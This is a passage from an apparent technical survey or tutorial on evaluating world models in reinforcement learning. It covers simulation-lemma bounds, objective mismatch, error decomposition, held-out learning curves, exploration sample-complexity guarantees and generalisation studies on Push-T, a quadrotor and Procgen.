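The bound also requires the model's error under a policy chosen to expose its mistakes, which is not the error a held-out test usually reports. A grid model without interactions between blocks is wrong in 0.07 per cent of right-half transitions, and using that figure would give a bound of only 0.26 out of 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$. But if a policy chosen to expose the model's mistakes caused a blocked push once in every ten steps, the error would be 0.1 and the bound would be 36.

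Rigter and colleagues also assume that the agent can find the best policy inside the model, and that the encoder keeps enough information for some latent dynamics to reproduce the real value of every policy. The bound therefore covers only errors in the dynamics. It does not limit the regret caused by an encoder that leaves out the blue block or a planner that misses the best plan.

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a variant for models trained on recorded data, with one term for the model's error on that data and another for how far the policy departs from the one that collected it. The errors still compound quadratically, so some methods keep imagined rollouts to fewer than ten steps.

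### World models recovered from model-free agents

Model-free agents learn how good each action is without training a world model, and yet their performance can go together with accurate dynamics. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, recover a world model from such an agent's Q-values. The Q-value $Q(s,a,g)$ is the total reward that the agent expects for goal $g$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Accurate Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation,

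$$Q(s,a,g) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(s,a)}\big[r(s',g) + \gamma V(s',g)\big],$$

where $P$ gives the probabilities of the next state. Ordinary Q-learning takes $P$ as given by the environment and adjusts $Q$ until the two sides match. Their method, P-learning, keeps the agent's Q-values, policy and rewards fixed and adjusts $P$.

Different models can fit the same Q-values. In a maze with one goal and a reward only for reaching it, the value of a cell depends only on its distance from the goal, so the Q-values don't determine which of two equally distant cells a move leads to. Q-values for other goals help to tell the cells apart. Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite deterministic environment, one goal with almost any reward function is enough to identify the model. Their general guarantee for random environments needs as many goals as states, but far fewer are enough when each action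 has only a few possible results.

In one experiment, agents trained on Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm, with only four goal positions for its fingertip. The Q-values were rough, with a squared error of 0.57 relative to their variance, but the recovered model's error was 0.00012 on the same scale. Policies trained entirely inside that model were nearly optimal for three new goals: a more distant fingertip position, a pair of joint angles and a pair of joint speeds.

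The researchers then varied the depth and width of the agents' networks, with ten seeds for each size. The rank correlation between an agent's return on its training goals and the error of its recovered model was −0.98 (95 per cent interval −0.99 to −0.95). Agents with higher returns also produced models that were better for training policies on new goals, with a correlation of 0.95.

This is the strongest recent evidence that accuracy and performance go together, but it is not evidence that reducing a model's error will improve a planner. A larger network may improve both the agent's return and the accuracy of its recovered model without one causing the other. The agents also did not plan with these models, which the researchers extracted after training. The physics was the same throughout, so the correlation does not cover held-out configurations.

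A second experiment shows that models can agree with each other without being accurate. On MountainCar, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, one agent trained on position goals and another on speed goals. The models recovered from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics.

P-learning is still useful for held-out testing because it yields a model that the experimenter can score when an agent makes no predictions of its own. It requires the agent's Q-values, so it does not apply to agents that learn only a policy.

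### Objective mismatch

The contrary evidence goes back to *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020). Engineers had long fitted a model to data from the whole range of a system's behaviour and then designed a controller around it. Reinforcement-learning agents have less data, most of it near the paths they take. Lambert and colleagues use the term "objective mismatch" for the difference between how these agents' models are trained, which is to predict accurately, and how their planners choose actions, which is to gain reward.

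"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" compares 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 of a simulated running cheetah. For each model, it compares the log-likelihood, which is higher when the model gives more probability to the recorded next states, with the reward that a planner earned using the model. Higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward when the test data came from expert runs, but there was no clear trend when the data covered the whole state space. This is consistent with the simulation lemma, in which only errors in states that the policy visits matter.

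Lambert and colleagues also built a model that was accurate but bad for planning. They started from a cart-pole model that earned a reward of 176 and adjusted its last layer, about 1 per cent of its parameters, to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 over five trials, while the likelihood slightly improved. The planned controls changed visibly at only one point in the episode. This shows that a model with a good average score can still be bad for planning, but not that ordinary training would produce such a model, since they searched for it deliberately.

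One remedy tested was to give more weight in training to transitions near the best path. This helped when data was scarce, but it requires knowing the best path in advance. Models trained only on points very close to that path did worse, because the planner did not stay exactly on it.

### Overlapping errors on Push-T

In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes and colleagues compared the prediction errors of successful and failed plans. They ran LeWorldModel and another latent world model, PLDM, on their four sets of Push-T episodes, which are increasingly unlike the training data. Errors rose from one set to the next, but within each set the errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped, so a threshold on error would have predicted failures poorly.

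The researchers conclude that unfamiliar inputs, more than the size of the error, cause the failures. LeWorldModel's success rate fell from 50.8 to 6 per cent on a recoloured background, which fits this explanation. Success stayed higher on green backgrounds, perhaps because the target marker is green in the standard scene. Neither result contradicts the simulation lemma, which assumes that the latent state keeps the necessary information. That assumption fails when the encoder represents a recoloured scene incorrectly.

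LeWorldModel's success rate on Push-T is 50.8 per cent with colour, size and shape unchanged, but 94 per cent in the paper's main comparison. The appendices show that the two tests use different trajectories. The main comparison uses 50 trajectories from the expert dataset, while the tests of colour, size and shape take their starts and goals from random-policy trajectories, which differ from the expert training data even before anything else changes. DINO-WM fell much further between these two tests, from 92 to 20 per cent. LeWorldModel's drop from 94 to 6 per cent therefore reflects the change in trajectories as well as the change in colour.

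The test sizes also seem to differ. A success rate of 50.8 per cent matches 130 successes in 256 trials and is impossible with 50, while 6 per cent matches 3 in 50. The 95 per cent interval around 3 in 50 runs from 2 to 16 per cent, so the colour effect is far too large to be chance. Differences of a few points between altered factors are much less certain.

A planner can leave the region where its model is accurate, as TD-MPC2 appears to have done on Push-T. After training on the expert data, it succeeded in only 12 per cent of trials. Maes and colleagues plotted its latent states and found that expert trajectories stayed among the training states, while TD-MPC2's own trajectories soon drifted away. The same code did well on other tasks when the agent could gather its own data, so the failure is unlikely to come from a faulty implementation.

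### Errors that actions share and errors between them

The split that Min and colleagues make, between the error in the average outcome and the error in how outcomes differ, has an exact form. Suppose that a planner considers $K$ action sequences from the same start. Let $z_j$ be the encoding of the real outcome of sequence $j$ and $p_j$ the predicted one, with averages $\bar z$ and $\bar p$. Then

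$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_j \lVert p_j - z_j \rVert^2 = \underbrace{\lVert \bar p - \bar z \rVert^2}_{\text{common error}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_j \lVert (p_j - \bar p) - (z_j - \bar z) \rVert^2}_{\text{between-action error}}.$$

Suppose three plans on the grid would leave the red block in columns 5, 6 and 7, and the goal is column 8. Model A predicts columns 3, 4 and 5. Its common error is 4 and its between-action error is 0, and it correctly ranks the third plan best. Model B predicts columns 7, 6 and 5. Its common error is 0 and its between-action error is about 2.7. Its total error is lower than model A's, but it chooses the first plan, which is the worst.

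An error common to all the plans can still lead to a bad choice. If the goal were column 5, model A would predict that the third plan reaches it exactly, but the real block would end up two columns too far. Whether a shared shift changes the choice depends on its direction relative to the differences between the plans.

Min and colleagues tested four kinds of model (PLDM, PreJEPA, DINO-WM and DreamerV3) on each of four tasks, using 256 new starts per task and 300 candidate plans per start. They ran every plan in the simulator, then used the real outcomes to correct one part of the predictions at a time. They judged each correction by how closely the ranking of plans by latent distance to the goal matched their ranking by true distance, and by the true error of the 30 plans that looked best.

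The common error was larger than the between-action error in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, correcting the between-action error still improved both measures of decisions more than correcting the common error did: PreJEPA on Push-T, TwoRoom and Reacher, DINO-WM on Reacher, and DreamerV3 on Push-T and TwoRoom. In the other ten combinations, at least one comparison was inconclusive or went the other way, but correcting the common error was never reliably better on either measure.

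Correcting the common error sometimes helps more than correcting between-action error. It did on Push-T and Reacher in a separate study of LeWorldModel, in which the agent carried out the average of the selected plans. The candidate plans in the main experiment all came from LeWorldModel's planner, so the pattern might also differ with another planner.

Training methods aimed at these differences have not yet produced a confirmed gain in planning. Min and colleagues compared six training objectives on four tasks with three seeds each. On Reacher, one objective cut the between-action error by 8.4 per cent more than ordinary further training did. Planning success changed by −2.3 points, with an interval from −8.1 to 3.5, so the true effect could be a small gain or a loss.

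### Closed-loop tests of video models

A closed-loop test lets the agent act, observe the real result, and plan again. *World-In-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to compare video models that differ greatly in how realistic their output looks. At each decision, a policy proposes several plans, the world model generates a video of each, and a second policy picks the best one for the agent to carry out. The four tasks are identifying a partly hidden object, finding the place where a photograph was taken, answering questions about a building, and moving objects with a robot arm.

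In the object task, what the researchers call controllability predicted success better than ratings of visual quality did. They measure it by how similar the predicted images are to the real images that follow the same actions, so it is a form of prediction accuracy. The test scenes were still new to the models after their extra training. The result therefore supports using held-out error to choose a model, as long as the error depends on the actions and doesn't only measure how realistic the video looks.

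Extra training on recorded actions and images raised the success rate on this task from 58.3 to 62.6 per cent for Wan2.1, a large video model. The agent without a world model succeeded 50.3 per cent of the time. Using 80,000 examples rather than 400 for the extra training added about three points. But the highest score, 64.8 per cent, came from Runway Gen4, a commercial model that took text instructions and had no extra training.

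Success also changed when the world model stayed the same. With a smaller video model, SVD, raising the average number of imagined futures per episode from 3 to 11 increased success from 53.4 to 61.0 per cent. In the photograph task, the researchers replaced the vision-language model that judged the videos with a simple rule that picks the plan whose predicted image most resembles the goal photograph. Success with Wan2.1 rose from 45.1 to 48.6 per cent, only five more episodes out of 144. The score that also rewards short paths rose more clearly, from 32.1 to 42.5.

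In robot manipulation, world models helped least when the agent already had a good policy for proposing plans. The best world model raised success from 44.5 to 46.5 per cent, or four more episodes out of 200. With a weaker proposal policy, the same model raised success from 24.0 to 44.7 per cent. A world model with the same prediction error can therefore improve decisions by different amounts, depending on the plans available.

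### When error and success agree

The simulation lemma gives an upper bound on regret, but it does not imply that models with lower error will succeed more often when all their errors are far above the level where the bound is useful. A large error can also be harmless. In *AnyGoal*, two models predicted badly on Cube-Hop, but one of them still reached the goal in 95 per cent of trials. Low held-out error and good decisions should go together when the test meets three conditions.

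*A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) presents a mirror-image form of the lemma, which averages the error over the states that the policy visits in the real environment. The experimenter can sample these states. On the grid, that means scoring the model along paths the planner actually takes from reserved placements, as well as on all transitions equally. The test should also include some of the rejected candidates, because testing only the chosen policy's paths can miss a better plan that the model wrongly rejected.

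**A small error in the chosen unit means a small loss.** Most world models predict a single next state and train on squared error, and Jiang points out that this does not make TV small. If the red block is in column 5 and the model predicts 5.1, the squared error is tiny but the TV is 1, because the predicted state never occurs. The squared error is still a good guide when the value function is smooth, so that nearby states have similar values:

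$$|V(s) - V(\tilde s)| \le L \lVert s - \tilde s \rVert$$

If the model's value function satisfies this condition, the gap between imagined and real value is at most $\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}$ times the average distance between predicted and real next states. Jiang's example is linear control, such as keeping a slightly disturbed system near a set point, where both theory and practice support using squared error.

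Suppose the goal is to move the red block to column 5. If the block is in column 7, the agent can walk around to column 8 and push it back. If the block is in column 8, this is impossible, because the block is against the wall and the agent cannot pull it. A prediction that is off by one column can therefore be wrong about whether the task is still possible, yet it adds as much to the average error as a harmless one-column mistake in the middle of the grid.

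**Decisions also depend on the encoder and planner.** Lower prediction error will not make up for a latent state that leaves out something the task needs, or for a planner that cannot find a good plan.

Jiang shows that scoring a model only on the rewards it predicts can favour a wrong model when outcomes are random, even though this seems to avoid the problem of units because reward is what the planner maximises. In his example, the first move leads to state A or state C with equal probability. Moving left earns 1 in A and nothing in C, and moving right does the reverse. A wrong model always predicts a third state, B, where either move earns 1/2. The test replays recorded actions without telling the model which state came up, so the true model picks A or C at random and has an average squared error of 1/2. The wrong model's error is 1/4, but it gives the best policy a value of 1/2 when that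 policy really earns 1.

### Finding the cause of a failed test

When an agent fails on held-out configurations, the experimenter can check the encoder, the dynamics, the goal measure and the planner, in that order. Each check is easier to interpret once the earlier ones have passed.

1. **Encoder.** Run Cheung and He's decoder check on real images of reserved placements. If the decoder cannot find both blocks, later errors may only reflect what the encoder lost. A recoloured background that confuses the encoder should show up at this stage. Where the simulator provides the true state, the experimenter can also give it directly to the dynamics model, as *AnyGoal* does, and see whether the failure remains.
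2. **Dynamics.** Take the planner's own candidate plans and run them all in the simulator. Rank them once by their predicted outcomes and once by encodings of their real outcomes. In the study by Min and colleagues, using the real outcomes raised LeWorldModel's rank correlation with the true result from 0.19 to 0.63 on Push-T and from 0.46 to 0.98 on Reacher. A jump like this places the fault in the predictions. Splitting the error into its common and between-action parts, and grouping it by event, then helps to locate the mistake.
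3. **Goal measure.** Check whether distance in latent space ranks the real outcomes correctly. On Cube it did not for any of the five kinds of model that Min and colleagues tested, so better predictions alone would not have helped the planner. If the encoder has passed its check, the fault lies in how the planner measures progress.
4. **Planner.** Repeat the earlier test with the real simulator, this time with a correct measure of progress as well. An agent that still fails needs more candidates, a longer plan or a better search method.

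The blocked grid test shows how a goal measure can fail even when the dynamics are perfect. In this test, the blue block stands between the red block and its goal. A planner that searches three moves ahead and minimises the red block's distance from the goal pushes the red block to column 6, next to the blue one. No three-move plan from there brings the red block closer, so moving the blue block aside doesn't improve the planner's score. If the planner instead counted the moves still needed, the detour would score better, even with the same three-move search.

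The experimenter can also replace one component at a time and count successes. The numbers below are a made-up example with 100 solvable test placements on the grid, and each row includes the replacements from the rows above it.

| Change to the system | Placements solved |
|---|---|
| None: images, learned dynamics, latent distance, 300 sampled plans | 38 |
| True positions instead of images | 44 |
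| Real simulator instead of learned dynamics | 70 |
| Moves still needed instead of distance | 91 |
| Search of all placements instead of sampled plans | 100 |

Here, replacing the learned dynamics gives the largest gain, 26 placements, so they would be the first thing to improve. The gains depend on the order of replacement, because a correct model may help little while the planner still uses a poor goal measure to choose plans. If two components seem equally responsible, the experimenter can replace each alone and then both together.

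## How much experience a target held-out error requires

If an agent's learned dynamics turn out to be its weak part, the obvious remedy is more experience. The agent can record more transitions, or record them in more distinct configurations. For example, it can record 64,000 transitions around one arrangement of the blocks, or 1,000 around each of 64 arrangements. Models trained on these two data sets will probably perform very differently on held-out arrangements.

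Variety matters because a small set of configurations contains accidental regularities. Suppose every training episode starts from one of 64 block arrangements that put each block in every cell exactly once. The red block's starting cell then determines the blue block's, so a model can use one in place of the other. More transitions from the same 64 starts will not correct this, but a few hundred more arrangements would.

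The agent changes the arrangement each time it shifts a block, so the recorded data contain more arrangements than the list of starts. Keeping the episodes short and reporting the number of arrangements in both is better than discarding every transition that leaves the starting set, because most of those transitions are the pushes the model needs to learn from.

### Drawing a learning curve for each budget

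A held-out learning curve plots the error on reserved configurations against the experience used in training.

1. Fix the reserved placements, the type of model and the exploration method.
2. For the transition curve, keep the starting arrangements the same and save a model after 1,000, 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 transitions.
3. For the configuration curve, keep the number of transitions the same and run new agents from 64, 256 and 1,024 starting arrangements. Each larger set should contain the smaller ones, so that a lucky draw of arrangements does not look like an effect of their number.
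4. Score every model on the same validation transitions, repeat with several training seeds, and plot the average and the worst tenth.

The experimenter should train each saved model until its validation error stops falling. Otherwise the curve mixes the effect of more data with the effect of more training. Sampling the small budgets from the final recording is also a mistake. A curious agent may discover blocked pushes only after 50,000 steps, and a random 1,000 transitions from its full record would include some of them. A model trained on that sample would then look better than any model the agent could have had after 1,000 steps.

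On a curve of held-out error against exploration budget, the sample complexity for a target error is the budget at which the curve first reaches that target. The final model error is the held-out error when the budget runs out, and the report should give it for the worst configurations as well as the average.

### An illustration with four measurements

Suppose the score is the share of held-out pushes that the model predicts wrongly, and the transition curve gives these illustrative values.

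| Transitions | Held-out error | Drop since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.20 | |
| 4,000 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 16,000 | 0.065 | 0.045 |
| 64,000 | 0.0425 | 0.0225 |

Each row has four times as much data as the one before, and each drop is half the previous drop. If the pattern continues, the remaining drops will be 0.01125, 0.0056 and so on, which add up to 0.0225. The error therefore approaches a floor of 0.0425 − 0.0225 = 0.02. The part above the floor halves whenever the data quadruple, so it is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the curve is

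$$\varepsilon(n) = 0.02 + \frac{5.69}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

An error of 0.03 requires $5.69/\sqrt{n} = 0.01$, which gives $n = 569^2$, or about 324,000 transitions. An error of 0.01 is below the floor, so no number of transitions of this kind will be enough. Reaching it requires more varied configurations or a different model.

A curve measured only on training configurations would not show the floor. Suppose the same model's error on its training arrangements is $5.69/\sqrt{n}$, with no constant term. At 324,000 transitions the training error is 0.01, and an experimenter who looked only at that curve would conclude that the target had been met, but the held-out error is 0.03. *Learning Abstract World Models with a Group-Structured Latent Space* (2025) found a real gap of this sort. It varied the size of the training set and found that a model without built-in assumptions about the environment's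 structure overfitted the transitions it had seen, while a model with them predicted unseen transitions accurately. That test held out single transitions, so a test on new configurations could show a wider gap.

### Extrapolating the fit

The floor is the least certain part of the fit. A curve with three free parameters (a floor, a scale and an exponent) passes exactly through the last three measurements, and small changes in the last measurement greatly change the estimated floor.

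| Error measured at 64,000 | Estimated floor | Transitions for 0.03 | Transitions for 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0400 | 0.009 | 159,000 | 127 million |
| 0.0425 | 0.020 | 324,000 | Never |
| 0.0450 | 0.029 | 7.3 million | Never |

The first measurement is not enough to choose between the curves, because the two alternatives differ from it by only about 0.01. The 0.0025 shift in the last measurement is less than half the standard error of a score from 1,000 independent held-out pushes. A forecast for 324,000 transitions is therefore a rough guide, and the experimenter can add arrangements to test the hypothesis that the model will never reach the target error.

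The same uncertainty appears in *RoboJEPA*, a much larger study by Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026). They trained robot world models with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters and measured the error of nine-step latent rollouts in scenes absent from training. For each amount of computation, they kept the lowest error that any model size reached. They fitted four kinds of curve to the results from models with up to 2 billion parameters and checked the forecasts against the models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

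| Curve, with $C$ the training computation | Floor, simulated kitchens | Forecast error, simulated kitchens | Floor, real robot | Forecast error, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $E + AC^{\alpha}$ | 0.075 | 0.0037 | 0.182 | 0.0020 |
| $E + AC^{\alpha - \gamma \ln C}$ | 0.171 | 0.0014 | 0.218 | 0.0006 |

Both curves forecast the larger models to within 0.004, but in the simulated kitchens one curve's floor is more than twice the other's. Checking a fit against a point it has not used, as Zholus and colleagues did, is good practice and takes little effort. This check validates the forecast over the distance tested but provides almost no evidence about the floor.

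The floor depends on the training method as well as the data. Training the models on ten-step rollouts instead of two-step ones, along with sharper images, lowered the estimated floor. The curves have computation on the horizontal axis and use the same recordings throughout, so an experimenter cannot use them to work out how many more transitions to gather.

A smooth error curve also doesn't show which target is worth reaching. In a simulated object-pushing task, no model succeeded until training had used about $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations, whereas models began to succeed on simpler reaching tasks after about $10^{20}$.

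A fit from one environment may not carry over to another. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) trained identical architectures on different Atari games with the same amount of data. Increasing model size kept improving results in some games, stopped helping in others, and led to overfitting in still others.

### Two budgets in one table

The floor of 0.02 in the illustration applies to 64 starting arrangements. Suppose the floor with $m$ arrangements is $0.004 + 0.128/\sqrt{m}$, which equals 0.02 at $m = 64$. The held-out errors are then as follows.

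| Starting arrangements | 64,000 transitions | 256,000 transitions | 1,024,000 transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.0425 | 0.0312 | 0.0256 |
| 256 | 0.0345 | 0.0232 | 0.0176 |
| 1,024 | 0.0305 | 0.0192 | 0.0136 |

At 64,000 transitions and 64 arrangements, quadrupling the transitions lowers the error more than quadrupling the arrangements. At 256,000 transitions, quadrupling the arrangements lowers it more, because little of the remaining error comes from having too few transitions. Reaching an error of 0.01 requires at least 456 arrangements, however long the agent explores. With 1,024 arrangements, it takes about 8.1 million transitions.

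### Guarantees for finite environments

Theorists have proved how much exploration is enough in several settings. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) studies an environment with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps. The agent first explores without rewards. It then receives any reward function, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step, and must find a policy whose value is within $\epsilon$ of the best, without exploring further.

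1. For every state and every step of the episode, set a temporary reward of 1 for being in that state at that step, and learn policies that earn it.
2. Record many episodes, each with one of these policies chosen at random.
3. Estimate the transition probabilities by counting what followed each state and action.
4. When a reward function arrives, plan with the estimated probabilities.

For small $\epsilon$, the number of episodes grows as $H^5S^2A/\epsilon^2$, apart from constants and logarithms. Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration*, reduced the power of $H$ to four, and later work reduced it to three. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, proved that three is the best possible when the transition probabilities may differ from step to step:

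$$K \approx \frac{H^3 S^2 A}{\epsilon^2}$$

$S$ is squared because there are $SA$ state-action pairs, each with up to $S$ possible next states, and an arbitrary reward can make any of the transition probabilities matter.

For the grid, which has 249,984 states and four actions, the formula gives about 250 trillion episodes when each episode lasts ten steps and the permitted loss is 1 out of 10. Because the grid is deterministic, trying each of the 999,936 state-action pairs once would reveal the whole transition function. The bound is much larger because it has to hold for every environment of that size, including random ones with no regularity from one state to the next.

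Knowing the possible rewards in advance removes one factor of $S$ from the leading term. But Ridel and Cohen's guarantee for that case has a second term, $S^2AH^4/\epsilon$, which is larger than the leading term unless $\epsilon$ is below $1/(SH)$. On the grid, that threshold is a loss of 0.0000004, so the saving has no practical effect.

Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, assume that the transition probabilities are a linear function of $d$ features of the state and action. Their algorithm needs on the order of $d^2H^5/\epsilon^2$ episodes, regardless of the number of states.

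These results bound the loss of value in one environment with one distribution of starting states. The simulation lemma links that loss to prediction error, but the theorems do not guarantee accurate predictions everywhere. Jin and colleagues call a state significant if some policy reaches it with at least a certain small probability, and their algorithm can ignore the rest because they hardly affect the value.

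Suppose every exploration episode on the grid starts with the red block against the top edge, and the block cannot leave that edge. Every placement with the red block further down is then insignificant, so the guarantee permits any error there and does not cover a test that starts with the red block in the middle of the grid. For significant states, the guarantee depends on the agent having visited them, which a hold-out prevents.

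### Guarantees for continuous systems

In continuous systems the agent cannot visit every state, so a guarantee has to say how knowledge of one state extends to another. Mania, Jordan and Recht (2020), in *Active Learning for Nonlinear System Identification with Guarantees*, assume that the next state is a linear function of known features,

$$x_{t+1} = A_\star\,\phi(x_t, u_t) + w_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the state, $u_t$ the action, $w_t$ random noise and $\phi$ a given list of features. Only the matrix $A_\star$ is unknown. Their agent repeatedly plans a path towards features it has measured poorly, follows that path as closely as the noise allows, and re-estimates $A_\star$ by least squares from all its data. With high probability,

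$$\lVert \hat A - A_\star \rVert \le \frac{\text{noise}}{\text{controllability}} \sqrt{\frac{\text{dimension} \times \text{planning horizon}}{\text{number of data points}}}$$

up to constants and logarithms. Controllability measures how strongly the agent can excite every direction in feature space, and the planning horizon is the number of steps it needs to do so.

Random actions can explore such systems very poorly. In one of their examples, the dynamics change once the state is more than 1.5 from the origin, and no single action can move it further than 1. The agent gets past 1.5 only if consecutive actions point in nearly the same direction. The probability that random actions do this shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions, whereas an agent that repeats one action crosses the boundary within a few steps.

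The error falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, as in the illustration, but without a floor. The floor is missing because the theorem takes the right features as given. It also requires that:

- the features are bounded and change smoothly with the state and action;
- some action can always keep the system near a planned path;
- the agent can reach every direction in feature space within the planning horizon;
- the noise is small, bounded and independent from step to step;
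- the agent starts with enough data for a rough estimate of $A_\star$;
- it can solve the planning problem, which is intractable in general.

The guarantee extends to states the agent has never visited, because once $\hat A$ is close to $A_\star$, predictions are accurate wherever the same features apply. On the grid, the guarantee would therefore cover the right half too if the features were based on the offsets between the agent and the blocks. But with a separate feature for every pair of block cells, each of the 992 reserved arrangements would have a feature that is never active in the training data, so the data would not meet the requirement to reach every direction.

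Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems*, do not need a fixed list of features. They model the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives each prediction its own uncertainty and assumes that nearby inputs have similar outcomes. Their algorithm, OPAX, chooses the policy that promises the most information under the most favourable dynamics still consistent with the data. After $N$ episodes of $T$ steps, they prove that

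$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{z \in \tau^\pi} \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \sigma_{N,j}^2(z)\Big] \le O\!\left(\beta_N T^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{\gamma_N}{N}}\right)$$

with high probability. Here $z$ is a state and action on the path $\tau^\pi$ that policy $\pi$ takes, $\sigma_{N,j}$ is the model's uncertainty about component $j$ of the next state, $\beta_N$ sets the width of the confidence intervals, and $\gamma_N$ is the most that $N$ episodes could reveal about the dynamics.

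Because the left side contains the square of the uncertainty, the guaranteed uncertainty shrinks as $N^{-1/4}$ when $\beta_N$ and $\gamma_N$ grow only slowly, so halving it takes about 16 times as many episodes. The bound limits real error only if the confidence intervals are valid. Sukhija and colleagues obtain valid intervals by assuming that the true dynamics belong to the family of functions the Gaussian process can represent. Most of their experiments instead use ensembles of neural networks, which have no such guarantee. The slippery-floor test on Push-T described earlier shows how misleading disagreement between an ensemble's networks can be.

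In a simulated pendulum, the uncertainty fell faster with OPAX than with random actions. But the convergence proof covers only states that some policy can reach in one system. A pendulum with a longer rod is a different system, so the guarantee does not extend to it.

### Guarantees on the number of training configurations

Another kind of bound depends on the number of training configurations. Suppose the experimenter draws $m$ training configurations independently from some distribution, and the error in each lies between 0 and 1.

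The calculation for a reused validation set, which combined Hoeffding's inequality with a count of possible models, also works here, with $F$ as the set of models that training could produce. Except with probability $\beta$, the trained model's average error over all configurations exceeds its average over the $m$ drawn by at most $\tau$, provided that

$$m \ge \frac{\ln|F| + \ln(1/\beta)}{2\tau^2}.$$

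For models described by 1,000 bits, a gap of 0.1 and $\beta = 0.05$, this requires about 35,000 configurations. A gap of 0.01 requires 100 times as many. The formula shows that the gap shrinks with the number of configurations $m$ but not with the number of transitions $n$, because a million steps in one configuration still count as one draw. For a gap of 0.1, a network with 15 million parameters would need about 520 million configurations even at one bit per parameter, so the formula does not give a usable budget for neural networks.

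The formula also covers only new draws from the training distribution, which gives the arrangements in the right-half hold-out a probability of zero. A theorem that covers them has to assume that the environments are similar, and ordinary similarity may not be enough. In *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) consider environments that have highly similar transitions and rewards and share an optimal policy. They prove that in the worst case, learning to generalise across these environments takes an impractical amount of experience, even if the agent can query any state. A stronger similarity condition makes the problem manageable.

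*Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives a bound whose controllable factor is the distance between the representations of training and test environments. *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that reusing a fixed set of training environments changes the dynamics the agent effectively learns from.

| Source of the guarantee | What it limits | Budget it counts | Where it holds |
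|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues; Ridel and Cohen | Loss of value under any reward | Episodes | One finite environment, from the same starts |
| Mania and colleagues | Error in the coefficients of the dynamics | Transitions | One system whose features are known |
| Sukhija and colleagues | Uncertainty of the model | Episodes | Reachable states of one system |
| Hoeffding's inequality over a set of models | Gap between training and held-out error | Configurations | New draws from the training distribution |

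No single row covers a model's error in unseen configurations. The first three count experience within a single environment. The last one bounds how far the error may rise on new configurations, but it doesn't give the number of transitions needed to reduce the error on the training ones. An experimenter who wants a number for a particular model has to measure it.

### Four training regimes for a quadrotor

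Zanatta, Malczyk and Alexis (2026), in *Flying on Imagination*, measured how the variety of training layouts affects a DreamerV3 world model for a small four-rotor drone. The drone must fly to a target through a simulated room of 16 × 7 × 7 metres with five upright panels, using a depth camera and its own motion sensors. They trained a separate model in each of four regimes: one fixed layout, five fixed layouts, panel positions from a Sobol sequence, and panel positions drawn independently at random. A Sobol sequence spreads successive positions evenly over the room, whereas independent draws can cluster.

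They first scored the predicted images and sensor readings on held-out recordings from every regime. Each model received one second of real data and then predicted without any more. On recordings with independently drawn panels, the squared error was 3.07 for the model trained on one layout, 3.56 for five layouts, 2.50 for Sobol positions and 1.47 for independent positions. Varying the positions continuously reduced the error, but going from one layout to five did not.

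They then trained a policy inside each model, with a million more steps of interaction. They flew 200 simulated episodes in every regime and in a harder room with ten randomly placed panels. The table gives the percentage of flights that reached the target.

| Training regime | One layout | Five layouts | Sobol | Independent | Ten panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layout | 99.5 | 89.5 | 72.5 | 75.0 | 54.5 |
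| Five layouts | 88.0 | 88.5 | 87.5 | 90.0 | 55.5 |
| Sobol | 97.0 | 96.5 | 92.5 | 89.5 | 72.0 |
| Independent | 91.5 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 |

The model trained on one layout has the best score in the table when tested on that layout, but it scores 45 points lower in the harder room. Testing it only on its training layout would have ranked it first. Training on five layouts raised success by 15 points in both continuously varied regimes, although it had not improved the predictions. It made no real difference with ten panels.

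Zanatta and colleagues suggest that fully random placement made the policy harder to train than Sobol placement did. The five-point difference with ten panels is about one standard error, which is too small to establish this. The model with independently placed panels had the best predictions across regimes, but the Sobol model had the best flights overall, so the lowest error again did not give the most successful policy.

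The real flights used no further training. In a corridor with five panels, much like the simulation, all four models reached the target in each of three attempts. In an L-shaped corridor with industrial objects as obstacles, the model trained on one layout failed all three times, and the other three models succeeded every time. With three attempts per model, the confidence intervals for the success rates are wide, from 0 to 56 per cent for the model that always failed. The difference between that model's three failures and the others' nine successes is still unlikely to be due to chance, though each training regime was tested with only one trained model, and another training run might have given different results.

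The study varies the number of layouts but not the number of transitions, and it tests nothing between five layouts and unlimited ones. It therefore shows that one layout is too few, but not how many are enough.

### Levels and frames in Procgen

The Procgen games allow a finer scale, because the experimenter can choose how many levels the agent trains on. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trained agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, using PPO, a standard method that learns a policy without a world model. The agents overfitted badly to small sets, and closing the gap between training and held-out levels took as many as 10,000 levels, far fewer than the bound on configurations would require for a network.

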